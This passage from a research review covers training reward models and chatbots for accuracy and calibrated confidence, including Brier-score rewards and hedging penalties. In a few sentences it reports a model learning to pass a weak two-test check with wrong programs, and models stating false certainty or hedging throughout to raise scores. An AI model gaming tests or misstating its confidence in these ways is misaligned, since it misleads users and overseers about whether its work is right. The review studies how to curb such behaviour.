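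Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new pairs to the training data. They rewrote answers that raters had rejected, making them longer or vaguer, for example, and kept them as the rejected answers in the new pairs. The reward model's disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists.

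The new pairs may explain this overcorrection. The added feature appears only in losing answers, so the reward model learns to penalize it rather than give it no weight. Training the model to give padding no weight would require some pairs in which the better answer is padded and others in which the worse answer is padded, with the better answer winning in both cases.

Leng and colleagues train a reward model on pairs of copies of the same answer that differ only in stated confidence. The high-confidence copy is preferred if raters had chosen the answer, and the low-confidence copy if they had rejected it. The reward model therefore learns to favour confidence that matches the answer's quality. On a set of school mathematics problems, the chatbot trained with it had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than with normal training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

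This method treats the raters' choice as correct. If raters chose a fluent answer that wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, the reward model would learn to give that answer high confidence.

### Rewards from checked answers

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives no bonus for style. Wen and colleagues also trained models with such a reward, given for choosing the right answer to story questions and for writing programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than in the main experiment. On story questions, the models' arguments became less convincing, and raters often said they were unsure.

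But the check has to be thorough. The programming reward in the main experiment checked programs against only two of about 34 tests per problem, and the model learned to pass simple tests with wrong programs. Many open questions also have no answer key to check against.

Answer length can still change under such a reward. *R²PO* (2026) reports that a common training method lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct answers stayed at 212. That would make length slightly better evidence of error, but the figures come from only 100 questions and the change could be due to chance.

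A reward for correctness alone also still encourages guessing.

### Rewards for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a *Brier score*, the squared gap between q and the result:

reward = result − (q − result)²

The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model says 60%, the gap is 0.4 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, so the average cost is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If it says 100%, it loses nothing when right and a full point when wrong, so the average cost is 0.40. For any true chance p, the average cost is:

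p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Changing the stated confidence doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. An honest model's average reward is therefore p − p(1 − p), or p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward doesn't favour a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict.

Some other scores don't have this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, which is higher.

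The researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions about sets of paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence.

| | Right | AUC | Calibration error | Error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

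A model that is right 63% of the time and always states complete certainty has an error of 0.37. Training on correctness alone seems to have produced a model close to this, whose stated confidence couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward almost removed the error with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, the error was still 0.21, which is large but less than half the error from training on correctness alone.

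This reward doesn't stop the model from guessing. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right and the model reports 20% confidence, it scores 0.04 on average, slightly more than the zero for declining, but the reader at least sees the 20%. The reward also needs questions with known answers, and it trains percentages rather than words such as "probably".

Rewarding a model for expressing doubt can teach it to hedge habitually. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, guards against models hedging throughout to raise the judge's score. Each description can include some uncertain phrases without penalty, with more allowed in longer descriptions. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.9, so five extra phrases cut it by 39%. But a penalty based only on the number of hedges also lowers the reward for justified ones.

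Hedging some messages can also make unhedged errors more convincing. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the messages in which an AI system was wrong, and people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, acceptance of the unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. The rise is small and may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as a sign that a message was safe.
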